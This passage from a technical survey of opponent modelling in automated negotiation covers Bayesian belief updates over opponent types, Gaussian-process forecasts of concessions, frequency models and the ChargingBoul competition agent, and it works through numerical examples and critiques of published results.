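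The reward also favours the result that the tests measure. A high ω penalises the agent whenever the demands don't add up to 10, so a high success rate is partly due to the reward's design. All the players were programs, and the human-like one followed a rule that fits the 81-state table exactly. It is still unknown how the method would do against people, who remember more than one round and tire or take offence.

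### Why 60 observations can be enough

With 60 observations for 81 states, the agent sees less than one reply per state on average. Counting can still work because play does not spread evenly over the table. If the agent keeps demanding 5, only the nine states in which its last demand was 5 can occur. Against the human-like opponent, about 34% of rounds would begin in state (5, 5), 25% in (5, 4) and 22% in (5, 6). In a game of 60 rounds, the agent would visit these three states about 20, 15 and 13 times.

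Twenty visits to state (5, 5) would be enough to correct a flat prior. The human-like opponent demands 5 or less there with probability 0.70. The flat prior puts this at 0.56, and after 20 visits the agent's estimate would be about 0.66. Most of the other rows would still contain only starting counts, but the agent would rarely need them to choose a demand. In a game like this, the number of observations per visited state is a better guide than table size to whether counting will work.

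This depends on the opponent's memory being short. Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, study repeated games in which both players move at once and the opponent's choice depends on the last *m* rounds. They measure regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it would have with the best policy against that opponent. For any learning method, they prove, there is some game and some opponent for which regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to

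√(A^(m − 1) · B^(m − 1) · T) / m,

where A and B are the numbers of actions open to the agent and the opponent. With nine actions each, going from a memory of one round to two multiplies this bound by 4.5, and going from two to three multiplies it by 6.

An agent usually doesn't know how far back its opponent remembers. Masoumian and Wright's algorithm runs several learners, each assuming a different memory length, and drops any learner whose earnings fall too far below its guaranteed level. The earnings lost while learning then depend mainly on the opponent's real memory instead of the longest memory the designer allows for. However, the algorithm suits long games, because it runs each learner for c⁵ rounds before it starts comparing them, where *c* is an upper limit on how much the starting state can affect later earnings. If *c* is 3, that is 243 rounds per learner, four times the length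 of Guy and colleagues' games.

### Why the planner never experiments

Because the agent concentrates on a few states, it learns those quickly and may never learn about the rest. Suppose both players have been demanding 5, and the agent has seen the opponent reply to state (5, 5) with another 5 ten times. Starting from one count per demand, the agent estimates that a demand of 5 will succeed with probability 15/19, for an expected profit of 3.95 crowns. A demand of 7 would succeed with probability 3/19, for an expected profit of 1.11 crowns. It would also probably lead to state (7, 5), where the agent's counts are still equal and the best demand is worth only 2.78 crowns. An agent that seeks profit therefore keeps demanding 5. It never enters state (7, 5), so it never finds out whether this opponent would back down to 3 after seeing a 7.

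Price and Boutilier describe this failure in general terms: an agent will not discover the best policy if the policy that is best for its estimated model avoids the transitions the truly best one relies on. They add that designers normally make the agent try other actions for this reason, most often by having it act at random some fraction of the time. Guy and colleagues do not describe any such rule for their agent.

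Better starting beliefs would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the opponent is the kind that backs down to 3 and stays there, and otherwise expects it to keep demanding 5. In a table of averages, this becomes a 5% chance of a 3 in each round, so a demand of 7 is always worth 0.35 crowns and never looks worthwhile. In fact, a 7 will either always fail or, after the first attempt, always succeed, and one attempt would show which. With 60 rounds left, that attempt is worth making, since 5% is above the break-even chance of a little over 4% worked out earlier. But a plan that keeps the table fixed cannot include the change in behaviour that would follow a success.

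Even if the plan did allow for learning, the ten-round horizon would leave only nine rounds after the attempt, with at most 18 extra crowns to gain. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if the chance of facing the yielding opponent exceeded 28%.

The agent sometimes reaches new states without intending to, because the opponent's replies vary and change the pair of demands. The flat prior can also lead it to untried states. Under that prior, a profit-seeking planner values an untried state at 2.78 crowns per round, so it will prefer one if a stubborn opponent leaves only 2 crowns per round in the familiar states. The agent explores in this case because its prior happens to be optimistic, and a more pessimistic one would have kept it in the familiar states.

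Whether accidental learning is enough depends on the problem. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), on software for online retail, reports that certainty-equivalent planning does well as long as the agent's own decisions keep producing informative data. In that setting, the agent stops learning about customers' clicks once it stops bidding for advertisements. In the demand game, the agent always gets some data because it sees a reply in every round, but those replies concern only the states it visits.

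A planner can account for future learning if the state includes the counts, so that each possible reply leads to a new table of counts as well as a new pair of demands. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes this larger problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In it, the value of the attempt at 7 would include what the agent could gain by using the reply in later decisions.

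## Updating beliefs over a few hypotheses about the opponent

An agent that counts replies learns slowly because it treats each row of its table separately. It can learn faster by using a short list of opponent types, each a rule that predicts the opponent's behaviour in every situation, because a single reply then changes the agent's forecasts for all situations.

Suppose a player in the demand game is either yielding or firm. Regardless of what happened in the previous round, a yielding player demands 4 with probability 0.9 and a firm player does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise, both demand 5. The agent starts with even odds and then sees three demands of 4. Each demand multiplies the odds that the player is yielding by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds reach 27 to 1, a belief of 96%. The agent now gives another 4 a probability of 0.88. An agent that estimated this probability by counting past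 demands, starting from one count for each possible demand, would get 4/12, or 0.33, and only if all three demands had followed the same pair of demands.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as any program that turns the history of play into probabilities for the next action. A designer can write the types by hand, generate them from the rules of the game or extract them from old records. In tests on 78 small repeated games, the agent was given ten types, including the true one, which it often identified within three to five rounds and usually within 20. A list of hypotheses can cover every possibility if the unknown is simple enough. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) uses a belief over all six possible rankings of a party's priorities and updates it at every turn of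 the conversation.

### One unknown price

Zeng and Sycara's Bazaar applies this idea to the opponent's reservation price. Let *h* be the history of offers so far, P_h(x) the agent's belief that the unknown fact is *x*, and C(a) the cost of making offer *a*. If the negotiation has ended, its value V(h) is the agent's expected payoff. Otherwise,

V(h) = maxₐ { −C(a) + Σ P_h(x) · V(h, a, x) },

where V(h, a, x) is what the agent can expect after offering *a* if *x* is true. The belief depends on the history, so the plan can in principle allow for what the agent will have learned by its next turn.

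Zeng and Sycara illustrate the belief update with a buyer who knows that a supplier's limit is either 100 or 90 dollars and gives each a probability of 0.5. The buyer also believes that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their limit. The supplier asks for 117, which is exactly 17% above 100. The buyer assigns that request a probability of 0.30 if the limit is 100 and 0.05 if it is 90. By Bayes' rule,

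P(100 | 117) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857.

The two likelihoods affect the belief only through their ratio. A ratio of 6 to 1 raises the belief from 50% to 85.7%, while a ratio of 2 to 1 would have raised it to 67%.

In the example, the buyer always proposes its average estimate of the supplier's limit. This estimate is 95 before the update and 0.857 × 100 + 0.143 × 90 = 98.57 after it. Zeng and Sycara suggest that the better estimate may give the buyer a better outcome and help the parties agree sooner. But 98.57 is a poor offer, because a supplier with a limit of 100 would refuse it and one with a limit of 90 would accept less.

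The recursive rule makes better use of the same belief. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 105, has one offer left, and faces a supplier who accepts anything at or above its limit. Before the update, offering 90 is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and offering 100 is worth 5, so the buyer should offer 90. After the update, offering 90 is worth only 2.14 and offering 98.57 is worth 0.92, so the buyer should offer 100, which is still worth 5. With two offers left at a cost of 1 dollar each, trying 90 first and then 100 is worth 4.57, compared with 4 for offering 100 at once. Trying 90 first is better as long as each offer costs less than 1.67 dollars.

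### What 500 simulated bargains compared

Zeng and Sycara's experiments also used a simpler rule than the recursion. A buyer and a supplier bargained over a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The supplier's limit came from the range 0 to 49 and the buyer's from 50 to 100, so a deal was always possible. Players who did not learn changed their previous offer by 1.5%, with a minimum change of one unit, and accepted any price within their limit. Players who learned kept a probability for each of the other side's 101 possible limits, started with an optimistic guess, and updated it with the 17% rule. They proposed a weighted average of their own limit and their estimate of the other's.

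Zeng and Sycara ran 500 bargains in each of three settings. They measured the outcome by joint utility, the product of the two parties' shares of the zone of agreement. An even split scores the maximum of 0.25, and an 80/20 split scores 0.16.

| Setting | Average joint utility | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Both learn | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither learns | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer learns | 0.15 | 28 |

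When both players learned, they split the gains more evenly and needed ten fewer proposals than when neither did. Joint utility tended to improve more when the zone of agreement was wider.

Joint utility was lowest when only the buyer learned. Zeng and Sycara explain that the buyer took advantage of a supplier who did not learn, and report that the buyer did consistently better for itself than when both learned. The buyer learns in both settings, so this comparison shows that a learning buyer does better against a supplier who doesn't learn. Showing that learning helps the buyer would require comparing the buyer's own gains when only it learns with its gains when neither player does. Zeng and Sycara tabulate no individual gains, and the joint utility can't be used to work them out, because 0.15 is consistent with the buyer taking either 82% or 18% of the gains.

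Their other remarks suggest that the buyer gained from learning. They call the outcome with one learner "buyer-dominant" and found no consistent bias towards either side when neither learned. It is reasonable to infer that learning raised the buyer's share from about half to well over half, but the exact size of the gain is unknown.

Learners and non-learners used different formulas for their offers, so some of the difference between them may come from the formula. Including a player that used the learners' formula with a fixed estimate would have separated this effect from the effect of learning. The published formula also doesn't fit the results. It gives the player's own limit a weight of 0.9 and the estimate a weight of 0.1, so a buyer with a limit of 75 who expects the supplier to accept 0 would open at 67.5. Any supplier in the experiment would accept that immediately, yet bargains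 between learners took 24 proposals on average. The experiments probably used other weights, perhaps the same two swapped.

### Several issues at once

For negotiations over several issues, Hindriks and Tykhonov build each hypothesis from a set of issue weights and a way of scoring the values on each issue.

For the weights, they consider every possible ranking of the issues. If there are *n* issues and issue *i* has rank rᵢ, with rank *n* for the most important, its weight is

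wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1)).

Three issues therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in some order. Using only the ranking loses detail, but it is often enough to find a good trade. The function that evaluates each issue's values can have one of a few shapes. It can rise, fall, or rise to a peak and then fall. A belief spread over several shapes can approximate a more complicated one.

Since preferences alone don't predict offers, Hindriks and Tykhonov also assume that the opponent starts with its favourite outcome and concedes at a steady rate. In round *t* they expect an offer worth

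u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

to the opponent. The likelihood of an offer *b* under hypothesis *h* is then proportional to

exp( −(u(b | h) − u′(t))² / 2σ² ).

A hypothesis gains probability when the utility it assigns to the opponent's offer is close to the utility expected from the schedule. σ sets how far the opponent may plausibly stray from that schedule.

Suppose an agent is negotiating with a seller over price and delivery, and knows that the seller wants a high price and slow delivery. The agent starts with even odds on two hypotheses. Under the price-first hypothesis, the seller puts a weight of 2/3 on price and 1/3 on delivery. The delivery-first hypothesis reverses the weights. The seller opens with its best value on both issues. This offer is worth 1 to the seller under either hypothesis, so the agent's odds don't change. In each later round, the seller keeps slow delivery and lowers its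 price by the same amount.

| Round | Seller's score for the price | Expected utility | Utility if price-first | Utility if delivery-first | Belief in price-first, σ = 0.05 | Belief in price-first, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 53% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 65% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 85% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 98% | 72% |
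| 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 99.9% | 85% |

The update favours the hypothesis that the seller cares more about price than delivery, although conceding only on price would usually suggest the opposite. The agent expects the seller to have given up a quarter of its utility by round 5, and the price cuts add up to that much only if price has the larger weight. The inference about weights therefore depends entirely on the assumed rate of concession.

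The agent uses what it has learned about the opponent to choose among outcomes with its current target utility. It proposes the one it expects the opponent to like best. It lowers its target only when it can't otherwise improve the offer for the opponent.

With *n* issues and *m* possible shapes for each, the full list has n! · mⁿ hypotheses. Ten issues with ten shapes each give about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, far too many to update. Hindriks and Tykhonov's factored version keeps one belief about each issue's weight and another about its shape. For ten issues, with ten candidate weights and ten candidate shapes each, that makes 200 probabilities. To test one candidate, the agent uses its current averages for all the other weights and shapes, calculates the utility of the opponent's offer, and applies the same likelihood. It must compute all the updates from the old averages before replacing any of them.

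Unlike the full version, the factored version cannot represent correlations between weights and shapes. Suppose the offers so far fit a seller who cares most about price and wants slow delivery, or one who cares most about delivery and wants it fast, but neither of the other two combinations. The factored version loses this information because it keeps only separate probabilities for the weights and the shapes.

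Hindriks and Tykhonov compared their learning agent with two others, each playing against the same opponent. In a negotiation over four issues with 810,000 possible outcomes, the learning agent obtained a utility of 0.83 and its opponent 0.76. The Trade-off strategy, which uses public knowledge of how similar the issue values are but doesn't learn weights, obtained 0.78 and its opponent 0.77. ABMP, which considers only the agent's own utility, obtained 0.64 and its opponent 0.56. With ten issues and the factored version, the learning agent stayed about as close to the Pareto optimal outcomes as Trade-off did, and reached a better final agreement. But when the learning agent had no prior knowledge of the subject, it sometimes made offers that were considerably worse for both sides than earlier ones.

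The learned preferences were good enough to be useful in the cases tested. Hindriks and Tykhonov did not check how closely these preferences matched the opponent's real ones, and left that to later work. They also used only one opponent strategy, which is a weak test of a method that assumes a particular pattern of concession.

### An opponent who switches strategies

Narayanan and Jennings (2006), in *Learning to Negotiate Optimally in Non-Stationary Environments*, drop the assumption that the opponent keeps to one strategy. Their opponent switches at random among a small set of strategies during a negotiation over price. A transition matrix gives the probability of switching from each strategy to any other. The matrix is unknown, and because it can change from step to step, the process is a non-stationary Markov chain.

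The agent's hypotheses are now about the matrix. After each offer, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and averages the matrices:

M_new = Σ P(Hᵢ | offer) · Hᵢ.

It applies the averaged matrix to its estimate of the opponent's present strategy and chooses its best response to the resulting forecast.

Narayanan and Jennings give an example with two strategies and three hypotheses. The hypotheses are that the opponent picks either strategy with equal probability at each step, always keeps its strategy, or always switches. The agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for these hypotheses. It then sees an offer of 100, whose likelihoods under the three hypotheses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The updated probabilities are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125.

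In this example the update does not change the forecast. Under the averaged matrix, the opponent has a 0.5 chance of keeping its strategy both before and after the update, because "always keep" and "always switch" have equal weight and cancel out. If the likelihoods had been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities would have become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the chance of keeping would have risen to 2/3. Starting from a 20% chance that the opponent is using strategy 1, the agent would then forecast 40% for the next step instead of 50%. With the payoffs in the example, the agent's two strategies earn 0.5 each at 50%, but 0.4 and 1.0 at 40%, so the update would change the agent's choice.

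Averaging the matrices also discards information. Suppose only "always keep" and "always switch" remain, with equal odds, and the same matrix applies at every step. Under either hypothesis, the opponent will certainly be using its current strategy two steps from now, but the averaged matrix gives this a probability of only 50%. The agent could avoid this error by forecasting with each matrix separately and averaging the forecasts.

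The method learns across repeated negotiations with the same opponent, so each "iteration" in the reported results is a whole negotiation. Narayanan and Jennings report convergence after 23.6 iterations on average when the opponent has three strategies, and 13.6 when it has two. These figures average over hypothesis lists of different lengths. With three strategies, the agent needed 7 iterations to choose among two hypotheses and 42 to choose among ten. Adding hypotheses to make the list safer therefore slows learning.

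Their benchmark was picking a hypothesis at random, which almost any method that learns should beat. *A Learning Based Approach to Modelling Bilateral Adaptive Agent Negotiations* (Narayanan, 2008) includes a more useful comparison. Against an opponent who switched strategies, its method earned 83% of what an agent that knew the opponent's strategy could have earned. A learner based on Zeng and Sycara's model, which assumes that the opponent doesn't change, earned 54%. Finding the true model took about 60 negotiations on average, which is practical for programs that trade with each other every day but not for a single sale.

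Both versions assume that the true matrix is among the hypotheses. Narayanan calls this a "crucial assumption" but considers it reasonable, because an agent that knows its opponent and surroundings well enough can include the true matrix in a long list of hypotheses. The agent must also know how likely each offer is under each hypothesis, and the example simply assigns these likelihoods.

### When the true opponent is not on the list

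Zeng and Sycara, and later Narayanan and Jennings, support their methods with Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem, which requires that the agent has not ruled out the opponent's real behaviour. If the agent's hypotheses leave out that behaviour, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them. More evidence then usually makes the agent more confident in the hypothesis that fits best, even though it is wrong.

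Suppose again that the yielding player demands 4 with probability 0.9 and the firm player with probability 0.3, but that the real opponent does so with probability 0.7. All three otherwise demand 5. In 20 typical rounds, the opponent makes 14 demands of 4 and 6 demands of 5. Each demand of 4 multiplies the odds that the opponent is yielding by 3, and each demand of 5 divides them by 7. An agent that starts with even odds therefore ends with odds of about 41 to 1, which makes it 97.6% sure that the opponent is yielding. After 40 such rounds it is 99.9% sure.

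This mistake costs the agent 0.8 crowns a round. The agent expects a 4 with probability 0.89, so it values a demand of 6 at 5.3 crowns and prefers it to the certain 5 crowns from demanding 5. But the opponent demands 4 only 70% of the time, so demanding 6 earns 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 crowns on average. Further observations only strengthen the agent's belief. The same happens with any opponent who demands 4 between about 64% and 83% of the time, because the evidence favours the yielding type above 64%, but demanding 6 earns more than demanding 5 only above 83%.

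An agent that counted the opponent's demands would avoid the loss. If it started from one count per demand and all 20 rounds followed the same pair of demands, it would value a demand of 6 at 3.7 crowns and a demand of 5 at 4.3. Its estimates would be rougher than those of an agent with a good list of hypotheses, but they could move towards any opponent's actual behaviour.

An agent can also fail when its hypotheses include every relevant behaviour but the opponent switches between them. Albrecht and colleagues describe an opponent who chooses at random each round between two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. The usual update multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions, so once the opponent has played both A and B, each type has a probability of zero and the agent can no longer form a valid belief. Adding the probabilities instead avoids this, but can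 leave the agent uncertain about an opponent whose type never changes. If the opponent always plays A, and the alternative is a type that plays A half the time, the agent's belief in the correct type reaches only 2/3, however long it watches.

### When the concession rule is wrong

An agent that is wrong about how the opponent bargains can reach the wrong conclusion even when its hypotheses include the opponent's true limit or weights. In Bazaar's example, suppose the supplier's limit is 90 and it asks for 117, which is 30% above its limit instead of the 17% the buyer expects. The buyer's belief in a limit of 100 then rises to 85.7%. If the supplier repeats its price and the buyer treats each repetition as new evidence with the same likelihoods, the belief rises to 97.3% after the first repetition and 99.5% after the second. A buyer who can pay 105 will offer 100 when 90 would have been enough.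 A buyer who can pay only 95 will probably leave, although a deal was possible.

The buyer could include the markup in its hypotheses, and Zeng and Sycara note that an agent can learn this percentage too. But a limit of 100 with a markup of 17% and a limit of 90 with a markup of 30% both predict a price of 117. If the buyer thought the two combinations equally likely before seeing this price, its belief in each correctly stays at 50%, because the price fits both equally well.

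The same problem arises in the two-issue example. The agent became 99.9% sure that price mattered most to the seller because it expected the seller to give up 0.05 of its utility each round. A seller who cares most about delivery and gives up only 0.025 per round, all of it on price, would make the same offers. Against that seller, the agent would be just as confident but would have the weights backwards. It would estimate that a deal with a low price and slow delivery is worth 1/3 to the seller, when it is worth 2/3. As a result, an agent that cares mainly about price could miss the best trade available.

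Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a σ can lead to wrong conclusions, but a larger σ only slows the error here. With σ = 0.1, the belief in the wrong weights is 85% after five rounds and 99.8% after eight. They also suggest that if the belief stays spread out, the agent should recognise that it isn't learning and hold firm. That safeguard would not work here, because the belief is concentrated on the wrong weights.

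A better check compares the favoured hypothesis with the data as well as with its rivals. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that does this during play. In the demand game, a yielding player has only a 1.1% chance of demanding 4 in 14 or fewer of 20 rounds, so the agent has reason to doubt its list of hypotheses even while its belief is 97.6%. The test could not expose the slow seller, because the wrong weights predict all of that seller's offers perfectly. The agent needs another kind of evidence in that case.

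An agent can also learn about the opponent's preferences from what the opponent says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds such statements to Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. A language model picks out remarks about preferences. Under each hypothesis, the probability that a party calls an issue important equals the weight of that issue. In a simulated negotiation among six parties, this reduced the average squared error of the estimated preferences from 189 with offers alone to 159. When all the parties used the method, they reached full agreement in 62% of runs, compared with 56%.

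Konishi and colleagues assume that such remarks are broadly truthful, which is doubtful when one party can gain by misleading the other. Even an honest remark may have little effect if the agent trusts the concession rule too much. If the slow seller truthfully says that delivery matters most, the odds of the delivery-first hypothesis double, but after five rounds with σ = 0.05 this lowers the agent's belief in the wrong hypothesis only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

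Another response is to limit how far any single offer can move the belief. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent built for a competition in bargaining and other economic games. The agent holds a belief over ten possible discount factors, which measure how patient the opponent is. In one game, a single erratic offer raised the average estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, so the agent judged the opponent to be patient and made a large concession. Arnold then changed the update so that the first offer has only a quarter of its normal effect and later offers have more. With this change, the erratic offer would have raised the estimate to about 0.844.

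The change helped even when the opponent's true discount factor was not among the ten. Against a rational opponent of this kind, the average error after three consistent offers fell from 0.053 to 0.023. Damping protects the agent from a single odd offer, but an opponent who consistently breaks the assumed rule will still mislead it, though more slowly.

Arnold also uses weaker evidence when the parties negotiate over a price without discounting. The agent ignores counter-offers and narrows the range of possible limits only when the opponent refuses a price. It doesn't need to assume a markup or a concession schedule, but it still assumes that the opponent refuses only prices beyond its limit, so a seller who holds out for more will mislead this agent too.

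## Predicting concessions within one negotiation, and what accuracy is worth

A customer's program and a computing provider's program may meet only once, to agree on price, processor speed and memory before a deadline. Neither has records of the other, and a list of opponent types would be guesswork. Williams, Robu and colleagues proposed a method for this case in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (2011). Their agent forecasts only how good the opponent's future offers will be for the agent itself, without trying to learn the opponent's preferences or type. It uses the forecast to decide when to settle and for how much.

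### Forecasting the opponent's offers

The agent scores each incoming offer with its own utility function and records the time. It divides the negotiation into short windows and keeps only the best offer from each. In the experiments, a negotiation lasted up to 360 seconds and each window lasted 10 seconds, which reduced thousands of offers to at most 36 points. The best offer in a window shows what the agent could get by agreeing. Keeping only that offer also removes noise, because when there are several issues, a small change in the opponent's utility can mean a large change in the agent's.

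A Gaussian process, a curve-fitting method, extends these points into the future. For every moment, it gives a bell curve of plausible values, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single value. The designer chooses a general trend, here a straight line, and a covariance function, which sets how closely the values at two moments are related.

A case with a single observation shows how this works. Suppose the trend puts the opponent's present offer at 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the offer turns out to be worth 0.55. For a later moment whose value has correlation ρ with the present one, the forecast is

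mean = trend + ρ · 0.10, standard deviation = 0.2 · √(1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.9, as it might be a few seconds later, the forecast is 0.09 above the trend with a standard deviation of 0.09. If ρ is 0.2, as it might be near the deadline, the forecast is only 0.02 above the trend and the standard deviation is still almost 0.20. The forecast therefore follows the latest offers at first, then moves back towards the trend and becomes less certain as it looks further ahead. The same principle applies with more points, but the calculation uses matrices.

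### Choosing when to settle and what to ask for

Let *t* be the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1. For each future moment, the agent calculates

E(t) = e^(−ct) · (average of uʳ under the forecast for *t*),

where *c* is the cost of delay and *r* is the agent's attitude to risk. With *r* = 1 the agent is neutral, and with a larger *r* it gives extra weight to very good deals. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent cuts the bell curve off at those limits and rescales it.

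Suppose there are three candidate moments. The columns for *r* = 1 give expected utility. The last column averages fourth powers, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Time | Forecast mean | Standard deviation | No cost of delay, r = 1 | c = 1, r = 1 | c = 1, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.335 | 0.042 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.348 | 0.123 |
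| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.270 | 0.128 |

If delay doesn't reduce utility, the agent should wait for the deadline. With *c* = 1, a neutral agent should aim for 0.7, because the small improvement after that doesn't make up for the delay. A risk-seeking agent with *r* = 4 still prefers the deadline, partly because offers there vary widely and include some very good ones, and partly because the formula applies the discount after taking the fourth power, which weakens the penalty for waiting. If the agent took the fourth power of the discounted utility instead, it would also choose 0.7.

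Next, the neutral agent chooses what to ask for at time 0.7. Williams and colleagues assume that the opponent will accept an offer if it is worth no more to the agent than the offer the opponent would be making by then. Asking for 0.70 succeeds half the time, so its expected utility is 0.35 before discounting. Asking for 0.61 succeeds 96% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.59, the highest available in steps of 0.01. Their printed formula multiplies *u* by the probability that the opponent's offer falls below *u*, but under their acceptance rule it should use the probability that the offer is at least *u*. With the printed formula, the agent would always ask for 1.

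The acceptance assumption is less plausible with several issues than with one. An opponent who offers a deal worth 0.61 to the agent has picked one that suits its own preferences, and another deal with the same value to the agent may be much worse for the opponent.

The agent lowers its target gradually, along a straight line from the current value to the new one. If its target was 0.90 at time 0.25 and it now aims for 0.61 at time 0.7, the target is about 0.88 after one ten-second window, when the agent makes a new forecast. It proposes a random deal whose value is within 0.025 of the target. If the target falls below the best offer it has received, it proposes that offer instead.

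### How well the forecasting agent did

Williams and colleagues tested the agent against the six best entrants from the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament for negotiating programs. They used three negotiation problems from the competition, each with and without a penalty for delay, and ran every pairing 20 times. The table compares neutral and risk-seeking versions of the agent, which played in separate tournaments. The normalised score shows where an agent's utility falls between the lowest and highest utilities that any agent achieved.

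| Version | Average utility | Normalised score | Runner-up's normalised score | Average utility against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r = 1 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.688 | 0.722 |
| Risk-seeking, r = 4 | 0.459 | 0.887 | 0.665 | 0.605 |

Both versions won. The risk-seeking agent earned less utility than the neutral one but got a higher normalised score, because its slow concessions reduced most opponents' utility even more. On the largest problem, no other agent scored more than 62% of the neutral agent's utility, but on the smaller ones some opponents scored slightly higher than it did. A version of the agent then finished third in the 2011 competition (Williams, Robu and colleagues, 2013, *IAMhaggler2011*).

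These tournaments compare whole agents, which differ in how they bid and accept as well as in how they forecast, so the results can't show how much of the lead came from the Gaussian process. Running the same agent with a fixed concession schedule would have helped measure the forecast's contribution.

Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Complex Automated Negotiation using Sparse Pseudo-input Gaussian processes*, raise two problems with the method. One is its computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of points. Using 360 windows instead of 36 makes each fit take about a thousand times as long. Their own agent, Dragon, summarises the *n* real points with a small number *M* of artificial ones, so the computing time grows with M²n instead of n³. For 360 real points and 20 artificial ones, this reduces it by a factor of 324, ignoring constant factors. In a test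 on artificial data, 20 such points gave nearly the same curve as the full method.

A tough opponent can also make the forecast too pessimistic. If the opponent barely moves for most of the negotiation, the fitted curve predicts little improvement, and the agent may concede heavily just before the opponent would have given way. Dragon therefore combines the forecast with its own conservative expectation. Chen and colleagues report that it outscored the top agents from the 2011 and 2012 competitions. Later agents have also used Gaussian-process forecasts inside a tree search.

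### Counting which values the opponent keeps

A concession forecast helps an agent decide how much to ask for, but not which of many equally good deals to propose. To choose among those deals, the agent needs to know the opponent's preferences. A frequency model estimates them by counting how often the opponent changes each issue between offers, on the assumption that a party holds on to what it cares about and changes the rest.

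Suppose a seller makes five offers covering price, delivery and warranty. Delivery is slow in all five. The warranty is one year in the first two offers, two years in the next two and one year again in the last. The price stays the same once and falls three times. A simple frequency model starts with a weight of 1/3 for each issue, adds 0.1 whenever an issue keeps its value from one offer to the next, and then rescales. The weights become 0.43 for delivery, 0.31 for warranty and 0.25 for price. The model also scores each value by dividing the number of times it appears by the count for the most common value of that issue, so a one-year warranty scores 1 and a two-year warranty scores 2/3.

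In the earlier two-issue example, where the seller conceded only on price, a frequency model would conclude that the seller cares most about delivery, which is the opposite of what the Bayesian agent concluded. The frequency model would be right about the slow seller who misled the Bayesian agent, but wrong about a seller who cares most about price and concedes at the expected rate.

Frequency models can compete with Bayesian ones under time pressure because they need little computing. With ten issues, one update takes ten comparisons and ten additions, while even Hindriks and Tykhonov's factored Bayesian model has to calculate 200 likelihoods for the same offer. When two programs exchange thousands of offers, even a crude count has plenty of data. Repeated offers distort the results, however, unless the model counts only distinct offers. For example, if a seller repeats its opening offer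 1,000 times before conceding, a value that appears in ten later offers gets a score of 0.01.

### ChargingBoul

*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that uses a frequency model and two simple statistics about the opponent's behaviour. It took part in the 2022 competition, where agents met the same opponent in 50 timed negotiations in a row. The frequency model learns within each negotiation, but the statistics come from the previous one, so the agent can't use them the first time it meets an opponent.

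To compute the unique bid index, ChargingBoul splits the list of the opponent's offers in half. If the later half contains more distinct offers than the earlier half, it adds one to the index and repeats the process on the later half. An index of 5 means that the later half had more distinct offers in five successive splits, the last of which leaves only the final 1/32 of the offers. The average utility index is computed the same way, but by comparing the average utility of the two halves. If the unique bid index is at least 5, ChargingBoul classifies the opponent as a Boulware negotiator, one who holds firm and concedes late. Otherwise, it classifies the opponent as a hardliner if the average utility index is 2 or less, and as a conceder if it is higher.

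ChargingBoul's own target utility at time *t* is

g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E)),

where *m* is the lowest target and *E* controls how late the concessions come. The default values are *m* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1. With these, the target is still above 0.99 halfway through, falls to 0.83 at *t* = 0.9 and to 0.70 at *t* = 0.95, and reaches 0.5 at the end. Against a Boulware opponent with a unique bid index of 7, the agent lowers *E* to 0.05. Its target at *t* = 0.95 is then 0.82, so it gives way about as late as the opponent does. It picks its offers at random from a band around the target, which widens with time, and accepts any offer that is better than the one it was about to make.

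ChargingBoul uses the frequency model at the very end of the negotiation. When time is almost up against a Boulware opponent, it lowers *m* to 0.3. It then proposes the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by the frequency model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The 0.6 limit keeps stubborn opponents from earning too much.

ChargingBoul came second in the 2022 tournament with an average utility of 0.724, just 0.001 behind the winner. A bug had kept another entrant, LuckyAgent2022, from reaching most of its agreements. In an unofficial rerun by the organisers with that bug fixed, ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when all the agents ran without their learning mechanisms, so its lead didn't depend on learning better than the others. Learning may still have helped, because a ranking doesn't show how much each agent gained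 or lost from it. ChargingBoul's position also depends on which agents it faces. In a later test by ANOTO's developers, whose agent uses reinforcement learning, it came tenth with 0.62.

### What entrants had to learn from 2024 to 2026

The competition has run every year since 2010. According to ANAC (2026), its aims include encouraging better strategies for bidding, accepting and opponent modelling, and building a shared set of test problems. Of its several leagues, the Automated Negotiation League is the one for programs that bargain with other programs, and its task changes each year.

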